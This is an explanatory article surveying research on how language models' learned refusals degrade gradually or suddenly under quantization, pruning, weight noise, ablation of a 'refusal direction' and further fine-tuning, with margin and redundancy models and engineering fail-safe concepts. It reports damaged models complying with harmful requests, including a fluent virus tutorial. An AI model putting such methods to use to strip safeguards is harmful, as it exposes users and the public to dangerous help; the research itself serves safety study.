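# Gradual and sudden loss of learned safe behavior when a model is damaged internally

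## What counts as damage, and what gradual and sudden loss mean

Developers train language models to behave safely, most visibly by refusing harmful requests. This training adjusts the numbers inside the model, which often change again later. People compress models to fit on phones or train them further for their own tasks, and researchers deliberately disrupt them to study how they work. Any such change, deliberate or not, counts as internal damage, unlike a change to the model's input, such as a cleverly worded prompt. As damage increases, safe behavior may survive, weaken gradually, or hold for a while and then collapse.

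Two hypothetical models illustrate gradual and sudden loss. Both refuse 96 out of 100 harmful requests when intact, and someone then deletes a tenth of their original weights at a time. Model A refuses twelve fewer requests after each cut, falling to 84, 72, 60 and eventually zero when 80 percent of the weights are gone. Model B still refuses 94 requests after three cuts, but only 6 after the fourth. A tester who stopped after the third cut would have wrongly concluded that B's refusals were highly resistant to damage.

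The dose is the amount of damage, and a degradation curve plots safe behavior against dose. Model A's curve has a long slope, called graceful degradation, while Model B's has a sudden drop, called cliff-edge degradation.

### Inside the model

A language model takes a text, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, adds one token to the text and starts again. The weights are the numbers in this computation that stay the same for every text, and even a small model has more than a billion of them. The activations are the numbers that the model computes for a particular text.

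Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token the model carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream, from the bottom of the stack to the top. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it, in a way that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write roughly like this:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

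Several attention heads work in parallel to produce the attention output. They move information between tokens, such as from a noun to its pronoun. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as refining and enriching the information the heads bring in. Because the outputs of heads and layers are added together, removing one only takes a term out of the sum, and the model still runs to the end and produces some answer.

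Models learn to refuse harmful requests through training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights until its replies resemble sample replies, which include refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Coalson and Hong (2026) point out in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that neither method constrains how the model implements refusal internally.

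Researchers can observe parts of that mechanism. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracks, layer by layer, the probability of words that begin a refusal. On harmful inputs, it rises from 0.05 percent at layer 12 to 1.4 percent at layer 16 and 19.6 percent by layer 37, while on harmless inputs it stays below 2.5 percent. Researchers can also find a "refusal direction" by averaging a model's activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. When Coalson and Hong removed this direction from the activations of four models, all four complied with harmful requests far more often. Barez and colleagues caution that such a result does not show that the direction is the only thing in the model that controls refusal.

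### How researchers score refusal

The usual measure of lost safe behavior is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Some studies instead count any answer that is not a refusal. This difference matters more for damaged models than for intact ones, because a badly damaged model may produce gibberish, which is not a refusal but is useless to an attacker. The vision-language study therefore sorts outputs into coherent refusals, incoherent text and coherent harmful answers.

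ASR alone does not distinguish a safe model from a useless one, so careful studies also measure over-refusal (the share of harmless requests that the model refuses) and general capability on ordinary tasks. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, show why refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts should be reported separately. They gave small open models 100 prompts of each kind and counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 stock phrases, though automatic judges like this make errors. When intact, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97 percent of the unsafe prompts and 51 percent of the harmless ones. After the researchers removed a quarter of its layers and briefly retrained it on data without safety examples, it refused 50 percent of the unsafe prompts and 6 percent of the harmless ones. A common summary score, which averages refusal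 of unsafe prompts with compliance on harmless ones, fell only from 0.73 to 0.72, even though the model had lost almost half its refusals of unsafe prompts.

The same score has a floor of 0.5, which is what a model gets if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Right after the layers were removed, before any retraining, the four models in the study kept between 75 and 85 percent of their original safety scores. Dhoka and colleagues found that the models kept between 29 and 64 percent when the scores were measured from 0.5 instead of zero.

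Capability matters because a model too broken to give useful answers can look safe. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) looks for weights whose removal makes a model safer. Its starting model scored 8.07 on utility and gave unsafe answers 22.8 percent of the time. Removing 3 percent of the weights uniformly in a single pass improved safety modestly but lowered the utility score to 2.70.

### Kinds of damage

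The literature covers seven kinds, each with its own measure of dose:

- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 in place of 16.
- Pruning deletes individual weights or whole layers, and the dose is the share removed.
- Noise adds random amounts to the weights or activations, and the dose is their typical size.
- Hardware faults corrupt stored or computed values by accident.
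- Ablation switches off chosen heads or neurons, or removes a direction from the activations.
- Activation steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, at a strength that the experimenter sets.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, and the dose is the number of training steps.

People routinely quantize and prune models to make them smaller and cheaper to run, and fine-tune them to fit a customer's task, usually without intending to weaken their safety training. Hardware faults also occur in ordinary use and are rarely deliberate. Researchers use noise, ablation and steering mainly as laboratory probes, because they can finely control the amount of damage and know exactly what changed. The distinction is not strict, since anyone who has a model's weights can use a probe as an attack. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) similarly distinguishes procedures designed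 to defeat safety training from generic disturbances such as rounding error or noise, and argues that generic disturbances can be enough to defeat it.

Any kind of damage on the list can be targeted, meaning aimed at the components that carry safe behavior, or untargeted, meaning applied without regard to where those components are. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an earlier finding that changing one specific 3 percent of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3 percent had a negligible effect. Because the same amount of damage can have such different effects, a degradation curve means little unless the reader knows how the experimenter chose what to damage.

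Targeted damage can also miss its target. The vision-language study ablated 30 components that looked critical for safety in a model that had already lost half its weights. The rate of coherent refusals was 32.5 percent, compared with 32.6 percent when random components were ablated. The study attributes this to safe behavior being spread widely through the model. The method for finding critical components may also have picked the wrong ones, in which case the damage was not actually targeted at safety.

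### Tolerance and transition width

"Gradual" and "sudden" describe the shape of a curve, and two numbers capture most of what matters about it. Let S(d) be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses at dose d, so that S(0) is the intact model's rate. One of the two numbers is tolerance, the smallest dose at which the model has lost a stated share q of its safe behavior, or S(d) ≤ (1 − q) × S(0). With q set at one tenth and straight lines drawn between the measured points, model A from the opening example has a tolerance of 8 percent of its weights, and model B has a tolerance of about 31 percent.

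Transition width is the range of doses over which most of the loss occurs. A workable convention is to measure it from the dose where a tenth of the safe behavior is gone to the dose where nine tenths is gone. Model A's transition runs from 8 to 72 percent of the weights, a width of 64 percentage points. Model B's runs from 31 to just under 40 percent, a width of about 9 points.

A degrades far more gracefully than B, but it is the worse model at each of the first three cuts. After the third, A refuses 60 harmful requests and B refuses 94. If nobody deploys a model with more than 30 percent of its weights removed, B's sudden loss falls outside the range that matters, while A's gradual decline produces harmful answers throughout that range. Graceful degradation is therefore not the same as robustness, but a wide transition does give warning. Someone who sees refusals drop from 96 to 84 knows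 that something is wrong and can stop, whereas B's scores give no sign of what the next cut will do.

Engineers who work on other neural networks often report only how much damage a network can tolerate. Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, put each neuron of a tiny network on its own microcontroller and argue that accuracy holds with up to 15 percent of the neurons dead. That figure doesn't show whether accuracy drops slightly or collapses when more neurons die.

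Real curves are less tidy than the invented ones and need not fall steadily. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization sometimes strengthens a model's tendency to refuse. Widely spaced doses also make the width less certain. The vision-language study places a sharp transition somewhere between 30 and 50 percent of weights pruned, so the width is at most about twenty percentage points but could be narrower. Widths in different units cannot be compared, since nobody knows how many training steps equal one bit of precision. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) claims that quantization shifts refusal gradually while pruning collapses it, but such comparisons depend partly on how the experimenter spaced the doses.

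### Fault tolerance and fail-safe design

When a part breaks, engineers want the system either to keep working or to stop without hurting anyone. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) distinguishes these outcomes using the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A fault-tolerant protection system keeps working despite an internal failure, usually because it has a spare. A fail-safe one withdraws permission to operate, so if the signal path that authorizes the beam breaks, the beam loses its authorization. The outcome to avoid is a protection system that fails without withdrawing permission, because the accelerator keeps running and nothing reveals the loss until the protection is needed.

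Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) sort the outcomes more finely in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. A system is fail-operational if it keeps its full performance after a fault, fail-degraded if it keeps working safely at reduced performance, fail-safe if it stops performing its function and moves to a safe state, and fail-unsafe if it can do none of these. The labels apply only with respect to particular faults, and they depend on where one draws the system's boundary. In electronic steering with two motors, a faulty motor that stops producing torque is itself fail-safe, but whether the car can still steer depends on how strong the other motor is.

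For language models, Coalson and Hong use the terms fail-open and fail-closed. Refusal fails open if a partial failure of the mechanism leads to compliance, and fails closed if the model still refuses. They judge current models to be fail-open because removing one direction is enough to disable refusal, even though other features also contribute to it. This is close to the collider's worst case. A language model answers by default and training adds refusal on top, so the model keeps answering when refusal breaks.

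Their proposed remedy, training a model to hold several independent refusal mechanisms, is fault tolerance in engineering terms. If one mechanism fails, another takes over, but a model that has lost all of them presumably goes back to answering harmful requests. A strictly fail-safe model would stop answering once it could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Ordinary models may have some redundancy too. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard vocabulary, distinguishes redundancy that designers add as protection from accidental redundancy, and notes that a system with no redundancy is hard to build. Any redundancy that standard safety training leaves in a model is accidental, and no one has guaranteed how much there is.

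It is less clear what the safe state of a language model would be. Refusing everything is the obvious candidate, but whether it is safe seems to depend on the task. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, and a failure minor if its harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service. Wrongly declining to explain a recipe seems minor by this definition, because the user loses only the recipe. Refusal is harder to count as minor when the question is about an overdose, or when the model is an agent halfway through moving a company's files. Robotics has the same problem. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) observes that engineers do not expect a faulty machine simply to cut its motors, because it must first reach a condition of acceptable risk, as a self-driving car does by pulling over. Even pulling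 over can go wrong, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions fail-safe maneuvers that might themselves provoke a collision.

Over-refusal also has a commercial cost. A model that refused every request whenever someone compressed it would be safe, but few people would use it. Sakharov notes a similar loss at the collider, where oversensitive protection dumps the beam unnecessarily and reduces the time for physics. Refusal is still the best safe state available for most chat uses, provided that studies report how much usefulness is lost.

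### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence concerns refusal, largely because refusal is easy to provoke and count. The evidence also comes mainly from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, because outsiders cannot prune or ablate a model they can reach only through a company's website. Many of these models are small; the four that Dhoka and colleagues pruned have between 1.2 and 1.7 billion weights.

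Researchers have studied honesty, fairness and other safe behaviors much less than refusal, and refusal may be a poor stand-in for them. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that quantizing one model, Qwen3-4B, could degrade its safeguards and its performance on bias tests while its truthfulness stayed more stable. This evidence is limited to one model and one kind of damage, but it gives some reason to doubt that a single curve can describe the loss of all safe behaviors.

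## What theory predicts about gradual and sudden loss

The refusal margin, m, measures how strongly a model favors refusing a request over complying with it. For example, m can be the score the model gives to refusing minus the score it gives to complying. The model refuses while m is positive and complies once m falls below zero. It can refuse two requests in the same words even if m is large for one and barely above zero for the other. A count of refusals therefore doesn't measure the margin, which can shrink a lot before any answer changes.

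### The margin model

Suppose damage does two things. It lowers the margin by an amount d on every prompt, and it adds random noise of typical size s, which pushes some prompts up and others down. Suppose also that the intact model's margins follow a bell curve across prompts, with mean M and spread (standard deviation) g. The damaged margins then follow a bell curve with mean M − d and spread √(g² + s²), and the share of prompts below zero is:

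share lost = Φ((d − M) / √(g² + s²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution (bell curve) that lies below x. The table applies the formula to two models with M = 4 and s = 0.5, one with similar margins on all prompts (g = 0.5) and one with widely varying margins (g = 2).

| Shift d | Share lost, g = 0.5 | Share lost, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 3 | 8% | 31% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
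| 5 | 92% | 69% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 83% |

The model with similar margins loses its safe behavior suddenly, like model B in the opening example. Its loss climbs from 10 to 90 percent while d rises by about 1.8, compared with 5.3 for the other model. In general, this rise in d is 2.56 × √(g² + s²). The model that degrades more gradually does worse at small doses, as model A did, here because its margins vary widely and some prompts start with small margins and flip early. About 2 percent of its prompts have margins below zero before any damage.

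The mean margin therefore determines how much damage it takes to cause the collapse, and a narrower spread of margins makes the collapse more sudden. Training that raised every margin equally would let the model withstand more damage before collapsing, but the collapse would be just as sudden. Training that raised only the weakest margins, which is roughly what developers do when they patch known failures, would delay the first losses and make the eventual collapse more sudden.

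*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives that, under slight noise, the rate of changed decisions is proportional to the size of the noise times the density of margins near zero, so the average margin hardly matters. The early part of a degradation curve therefore depends on how many near-zero margins the test prompts produce, and a benchmark of blatantly harmful requests probably produces few.

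Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, uses this reasoning to explain why one model still refused 98 percent of harmful requests in every compressed version, down to about 1.1 bits per weight. Ferrara proposes that refusal has wide margins because safety training targets it directly, while a behavior that nobody trained directly, such as not volunteering stereotypes, has narrow margins and should be lost first. The study didn't measure the margins. When an independent judge scored the open-ended answers, the stereotype rate was 24 percent at the mildest compression scored and 27 percent at the harshest, so the predicted decline is hard to see.

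### Why noise alone cannot explain a collapse

If d is zero, damage only adds noise, which is as likely to raise a margin as to lower it. A prompt with margin m then flips with probability Φ(−m/s), which approaches one half as the noise grows but never reaches it. Noise of this kind therefore cannot remove more than half of a model's refusals.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, use a noise-only version of the model to explain sudden loss. They rounded the numbers in the KV cache, where a model stores activations for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In their proposition, a refusal of a single prompt flips less than 5 percent of the time while its margin exceeds 1.65 times the noise, and more than 25 percent of the time once its margin is below 0.67 times the noise. If the typical margin is γ, most of the change happens as the noise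 grows from about 0.6γ to 1.5γ. They conclude that narrow margins produce sharp collapses.

The paper's own measurements far exceed the proposition's limit of one half. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3 percent of its refusals in one setting, and Gemma-2-9B lost 91.8 percent in another. The loss also rose faster than the proposition allows. Gemma lost only 0.8 percent at 3 bits but collapsed at 2. Going from 3 bits to 2 makes the rounding steps 7/3 times as coarse, because 3 bits divide the range into 7 steps and 2 bits divide it into 3. Even if every prompt had the same margin, which gives the steepest possible rise, a loss of 0.8 percent would grow only to about 15 percent.

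So symmetric noise in the margin cannot fully explain the result. The simplest additional explanation is a systematic shift toward compliance, meaning a positive d. Noise in the model's individual scores could create such a shift, because refusal competes with many possible ways of starting a helpful answer, and noise will probably raise the score of at least one of them. The length of a refusal may also matter. If a refusal has to survive ten successive word choices and each holds with probability 0.9, only 35 percent of refusals survive. Some of the counted losses may also be broken text that the classifier mistook for compliance, since Qwen's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose about 1,800-fold at 6 bits.

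### Margins measured in quantized models

The most direct tests of the margin model involve simpler choices than whether to refuse. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) compares about 100,000 token choices before and after quantization in each of two diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47 percent flipped in one model and 51 percent in the other, close to the half that symmetric noise predicts for near ties. A bell-curve formula with one fitted constant matched the two models' flip rates to within 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points on average.

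Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the formula on reward models, which score candidate answers so that developers can train a language model or pick its best reply. Here the margin is the difference between two answers' scores. They rounded eight reward models to 4 bits by several methods and took the noise size s from how much the margins changed. In all 30 combinations of model and method, between 89 and 100 percent of the flips happened where the original margin was less than twice the noise size. With one of the methods, 24.9 percent of the smallest Qwen model's decisions fell in that range, compared with 7.0 percent of the largest's, which fits the finding that small models flipped more often.

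The formula was much better at ranking decisions by risk than at predicting how many would flip. It predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations. For the smallest model, for example, it predicted 11.8 percent, but only 7.5 percent flipped. For ordinary language models acting as judges, it sometimes predicted too few, at worst 23.6 percent when 37.6 percent flipped. Those judges changed decisions whose margins were three to five times the noise, which would be very rare if the noise followed a bell curve. Decisions with margins that are large compared with the noise may therefore be less safe than the formula suggests.

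Flips in reward models can also cancel out. One model changed 4 percent of its decisions while its accuracy stayed at 88.4 percent, because 60 decisions became wrong and 59 became right. Few flips can cancel out in refusals of harmful requests, because nearly all of these decisions start on the safe side of zero. Even perfectly symmetric noise therefore mostly removes refusals.

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, separated the shift from the noise. They compressed Laya, a small model that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named options. On half of 1,494 test items, they fitted a straight line that predicts each margin after rounding from the margin before, and then used the line to predict flips on the other half. The line's slope stayed close to 1, so rounding did not shrink margins in proportion. It lowered them by a roughly constant amount and scattered them:

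| Precision | Shift in margin | Noise | Observed flips | Predicted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 bits | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| 3 bits | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% | 13.7% |

The shift d nearly triples between 4 bits and 3, so equal steps in dose do not produce equal steps in d. A curve plotted against bits can therefore look abrupt even if margins vary widely. A sudden drop could come from similar margins or from uneven steps in d, and the degradation curve alone is not enough to determine which.

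The formula overestimated how many decisions would flip when Khan and Tiwari deleted layers. After they removed the top 8 of Laya's 28 layers, the slope fell to 0.11, but only 2.4 percent of decisions flipped, compared with a predicted 11.6 percent. Shrinking a margin toward zero does not change its sign, although it presumably leaves the decision more vulnerable to further damage. The simple margin model works better for rounding than for removing whole parts.

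The choice of test items mattered as much as the damage. On items like Laya's training data, the median margin was 5.7, and one method of rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3 percent of decisions. On public exam questions, where Laya was often close to guessing, the median margin was 0.7, and the same rounding changed 21.4 percent. Refusal probably has no single degradation curve either, because an obvious request for a weapon and an ambiguous question about chemistry are likely to have very different margins.

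### Redundant pathways

The margin model treats refusal as one quantity that damage wears down. A model might instead have several pathways, any one of which can produce a refusal when the others fail. If there are n of them and damage leaves each one working with probability p, independently of the rest, the model loses a refusal only when all of them fail:

share lost = (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.5, a model with one pathway loses 50 percent of its refusals and a model with ten loses 0.1 percent. At p = 0.1, the losses are 90 percent and 35 percent.

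Redundancy also lets a model tolerate much more damage, but the model then loses its safe behavior over a much narrower range of damage. With one pathway, the loss rises from 10 to 90 percent as the pathway's chance of failing rises from 10 to 90 percent. With ten, the loss stays below 10 percent until each pathway's chance of failing reaches 79 percent, and it passes 90 percent when that chance reaches 99 percent. If training in several independent refusal mechanisms works as Coalson and Hong hope, the resulting model may fail with less warning.

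Pathways may also make contributions that add up, instead of serving as backups for each other. This seems natural in a transformer, where each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the margin is the sum of L independent contributions of similar size, its mean grows in proportion to L and its spread only in proportion to √L. Going from 1 contribution to 16 multiplies the mean by 16 and the spread by 4, so the threshold is 16 times as far away and the transition is a quarter as wide relative to that distance.

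Xu and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a formal result, that models with safety distributed over many layers degrade gradually because the spread of their margins grows as √L. They leave out the faster growth of the mean in this calculation, which makes the transition relatively sharper. The gain in tolerance also assumes that the total damage stays the same as L grows. Quantizing a whole model disturbs every contribution at once, so the total shift also grows with L. The threshold then stays at the same dose per layer, and the only change is that the collapse becomes steeper.

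All these benefits depend on the pathways failing independently. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that a single event disables every pathway. At p = 0.5, a model with ten pathways then loses 5.1 percent of its refusals instead of 0.1 percent, and adding more pathways cannot bring the loss below 5 percent.

Having several refusal pathways does not make a model redundant if one fault can disable them all. For example, ten pathways that rely on the same earlier judgment that a request is harmful would fail together if damage corrupted that judgment. Shared causes of failure are common in hardware. Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019), in *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, point out that chips reuse the same arithmetic units for successive layers, so a single broken unit can set values to zero in several layers. In a language model, the shared cause can be an early layer on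 which everything later depends. When Xu and colleagues kept the first layer's cache at full precision in Qwen and quantized the rest, the loss of refusals fell from 90.3 to 5.4 percent.

### Classical theory of failing neurons

Engineers worked on these questions well before language models existed, mostly for networks they hoped to build directly into chips. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, define tolerance by the error in a network's output. Suppose an intact network computes a target function to within an error ε′, and its user can accept a larger error ε. The network tolerates N failures if its output stays within ε of the target for every input, no matter which N neurons fail.

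For a network with one layer of neurons, this gives a simple limit. Each neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the network multiplies by a weight and adds to the total. A neuron that crashes outputs zero, so its loss moves the total by at most its weight. The network therefore tolerates N crashes as long as:

N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_max

where w_max is the largest weight. With an actual error of 0.02, an acceptable error of 0.10 and a largest weight of 0.01, the network can lose any 8 neurons. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that this bound is tight, because the worst case removes the neurons with the largest weights on an input where all of them are fully active. The same reasoning carries over to refusal. If losing a component can lower a prompt's margin by at most w, a refusal with margin m survives the loss of any number of components smaller than m/w.

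However, no network tolerates even one neuron that sends an arbitrary value instead of zero if nothing limits the size of that value. Deleting parts of a model is therefore a different kind of damage from corrupting the same number of parts.

Worst-case bounds can be too pessimistic for random failures, so El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, estimate the average error instead. Their estimate depends on the size of the weights and on how strongly each neuron reacts to its inputs, and it can grow exponentially with the number of layers the error passes through. They also show that testing every case is infeasible, because a chip with 150 neurons that might lose 50 of them has about 2 × 10⁴⁰ possible damaged versions, and each would need testing on every input.

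Experimenters sample the possibilities through fault injection. They set randomly chosen weights or neurons to zero, measure performance, and repeat with more faults to plot performance against the number of faults. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, warn that the effects of individual faults do not simply add up when several occur together. They also note that a network may perform adequately up to some number of faults and then fail abruptly, as model B does.

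Researchers long disagreed about whether neural networks tolerate faults by default. Those who thought so pointed to experiments and to the brain, which keeps working as neurons die. Kulakov and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed units from networks without harming performance, and a result that one type of network could lose up to 40 percent of its units. Others replied that networks had to be trained to tolerate faults. Some also doubted that a network's extra neurons were idle spares, since the network might use all its resources to balance accuracy against speed.

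El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a network with only as many neurons as its task needs cannot tolerate the failure of any of them, because a neuron whose loss did no harm would not have been needed. Real networks usually have more neurons than they need, which lets them tolerate some failures.

But tolerance depends on training as well as size. Duddu and colleagues trained two image classifiers with the same architecture and used regularization, a penalty on large weights, for only one of them. After both lost half of the parameters in their fully connected layers, the regularized network was 84.8 percent accurate and the other was 54.5 percent accurate. They attribute the difference to the penalty, which they say spreads the work evenly across connections, while the network trained without it relies heavily on a few.

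Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, has a similar aim. Senysh and Bychkov repeat the common interpretation that a network of n neurons trained this way is an average of 2ⁿ overlapping smaller networks. On this view, losing a neuron leaves one of those smaller networks, which has already learned the task. They only sketch a proof that this limits the harm from losing a neuron, and dropout prepares a network for random losses, not for the removal of its most important parts.

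Most of these results concern small networks with a single task. A large language model surely has more neurons than it needs to produce fluent text, but it may not have more than it needs for refusal, which it learns late in training and which may depend on a small part of the network.

### Smooth change under a yes-or-no score

In the margin model, refusals can collapse suddenly even though the margin shrinks steadily. In the example with g = 0.5, the average margin has fallen by half, from 4 to 2, at d = 2, but only 0.2 percent of refusals are lost. At d = 3 the margin has fallen by three quarters, and the loss is still only 8 percent. The average margin falls in a straight line as d increases, while the refusal rate barely changes at first and then drops sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a score that counts only whether a quantity has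 passed a threshold can jump from 0 to 1 while the quantity itself changes smoothly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo popularized this argument in 2023, in a debate about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. They replotted such results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes.

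A score that requires several things to go right at once exaggerates a decline in each of them. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows that if an answer has k parts and each is independently correct with probability s, the whole answer is correct with probability sᵏ. With ten parts, a decline in s from 0.95 to 0.80 lowers the score from 60 to 11 percent. A safety test that required the model to refuse all ten rewordings of a request would exaggerate a decline in refusals in the same way.

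A yes-or-no score creates an artificial cliff only when prompts reach their thresholds at about the same dose. Each prompt's score flips abruptly, but the average over prompts with very different margins declines gradually, as in the example with g = 2.

There is some evidence that damage changes a model's internals gradually. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a model's activations, and tracks how they change as the model's numerical precision is reduced. At 6 bits, 48.7 percent of the features in Gemma-2-2B had become blurred and none had been destroyed. The study found no precision at which features suddenly failed, but it did not examine refusal.

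Some jumps are not caused by the scoring method. Barez and colleagues note that sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on exam questions with the probability of the correct answer and found the same tipping point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had learned addition from different random starting points. The models' results still fell into separate clusters when scored by a continuous error instead of exact match. All three sources concern how abilities arise in training, so they show that real jumps are possible in language models but not that damage causes them.

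Measuring the margin alongside the refusal rate can distinguish the two cases. If the margin declines smoothly while refusals collapse, the threshold caused the sudden drop in refusals. If the margin also drops suddenly, part of the mechanism probably failed at that dose. The harm is the same in both cases, because a model whose margin is barely negative still gives the harmful answer. But a smoothly falling margin can warn testers of damage before the refusal rate shows it.

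## Random changes to the weights

The simplest untargeted way to damage a model is to add random numbers to its weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* to four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights each, which were Vicuna, Mistral, and the chat versions of LLaMA2 and LLaMA3. Small changes had little effect on the models' safety, but larger ones made it drop sharply. They called this pattern the "safety basin" because its graph has a flat floor and steep walls.

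### The safety basin

One can treat a model's weights as a single long list of numbers, and so as a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Peng and colleagues drew a random number from a bell curve for every weight, which gives a direction d in that space, and moved the model along it:

damaged weights = θ + α × d

Here θ stands for the original weights and α is the dose. Some layers have much larger weights than others, so the researchers rescaled d within each layer to have the same norm as that layer's weights. At α = 0.1, each layer's weights therefore change by a tenth of their norm. The researchers varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps, with negative values moving the weights in the opposite direction. At each step they gave the model the first 80 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

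All four models stayed about as safe as the originals when α, the size of the random change, was small. At larger values, the attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply over a short range until the models were no longer safe, a change the paper compares to a step function. The safe regions, or basins, differed in width and depth, but every model had one, including when the researchers changed the weights along two random directions at once.

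Capability, unlike safety, did not drop suddenly. LLaMA2's accuracy on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed gradually along the same kind of line. It peaked slightly away from the original weights for abstract algebra (α = 0.2) and US foreign policy (α = 0.15). Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, dispute this. They added noise to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, and marked the models' full written answers right or wrong. General knowledge, mathematics and coding had basins too. The decline was smooth only when the score used the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, and they attribute the earlier result to this kind of scoring. The difficulty of the questions may also have mattered.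 In Peng and colleagues' plots, accuracy stays between about 20 and 60 percent on an exam where guessing earns 25 percent. When a model is close to guessing, its preferred answer is only slightly ahead of the others on many questions, so even a little noise should start to lower its score. The contrast between safety and capability probably comes more from the tests than from anything special about safety training.

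### How steep the edge is

Twenty steps across a range of 1.0 put the doses about 0.05 apart, so the grid cannot distinguish an instant collapse from one that happens as the dose rises by 5 percent of each layer's size. The lowest measured failure rate is also uncertain, because a model that fails on none of 80 prompts could still have a true failure rate of almost 4 percent.

Chen and colleagues tested a finer grid of noise sizes on Qwen2.5-7B, adding noise of the same typical size to every weight. The intact model solved 88 percent of the coding problems. It solved 80 percent at a noise size of 0.003, 45 percent at 0.005 and none at 0.006. Its tolerance, the noise size at which it loses a tenth of its score, is therefore about 0.0031, and its transition width is about 0.0025. Although the transition is four fifths as wide as the tolerance, this edge of the basin would look like a sudden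 drop on a coarse plot. Refusal may have a steeper edge than coding, but the 2024 grid is too coarse to establish that.

Keyword scoring is another reason for doubt, because it counts gibberish as a successful attack. Peng and colleagues replaced the keyword list with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and found a similar basin. They also found that LLaMA2's perplexity on ordinary prompts stayed low until α passed 0.4 in either direction, so its text was still fluent at values of α where the ASR was already high.

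The paper's sample answers, all from one random direction, are less clear-cut. Whether the model lost its refusals or its arithmetic first depended on the side of the basin. At α = −0.25 it solved a simple arithmetic problem but agreed to write a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. The tutorial was fluent but confused, and began by advising the reader to identify the needs of the people they were trying to help. At α = +0.25 the model still refused the virus request but could no longer do the arithmetic. At −0.5 and +0.5 it produced gibberish.

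Fluent text that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) added noise to activations instead of weights, and one small model's refusal rate fell from 73 to 24 percent. Only a minority of the new on-topic answers followed the harmful request. The walls of the safety basin therefore reliably show where a model stops refusing, but they are a less reliable guide to where it starts giving an attacker useful help.

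Random changes to the weights removed nearly all refusals, whereas under the margin model symmetric noise should remove at most half. Noise that is symmetric in the weights must therefore reduce refusal more than it increases it. This may be because refusal depends on fairly small adjustments made late in training, which noise disrupts before it destroys the older tendency to continue a text. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

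The results also depend on the choice of prompts. AdvBench's blatantly harmful requests probably have large and similar margins, which would make the collapse sudden. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, gave a very different curve. Four of six known jailbreaks worked on the intact LLaMA2, and some slightly damaged versions resisted more of them than the original did. This makes sense if a jailbreak pushes the margin just below zero, where a small disturbance can push it back.

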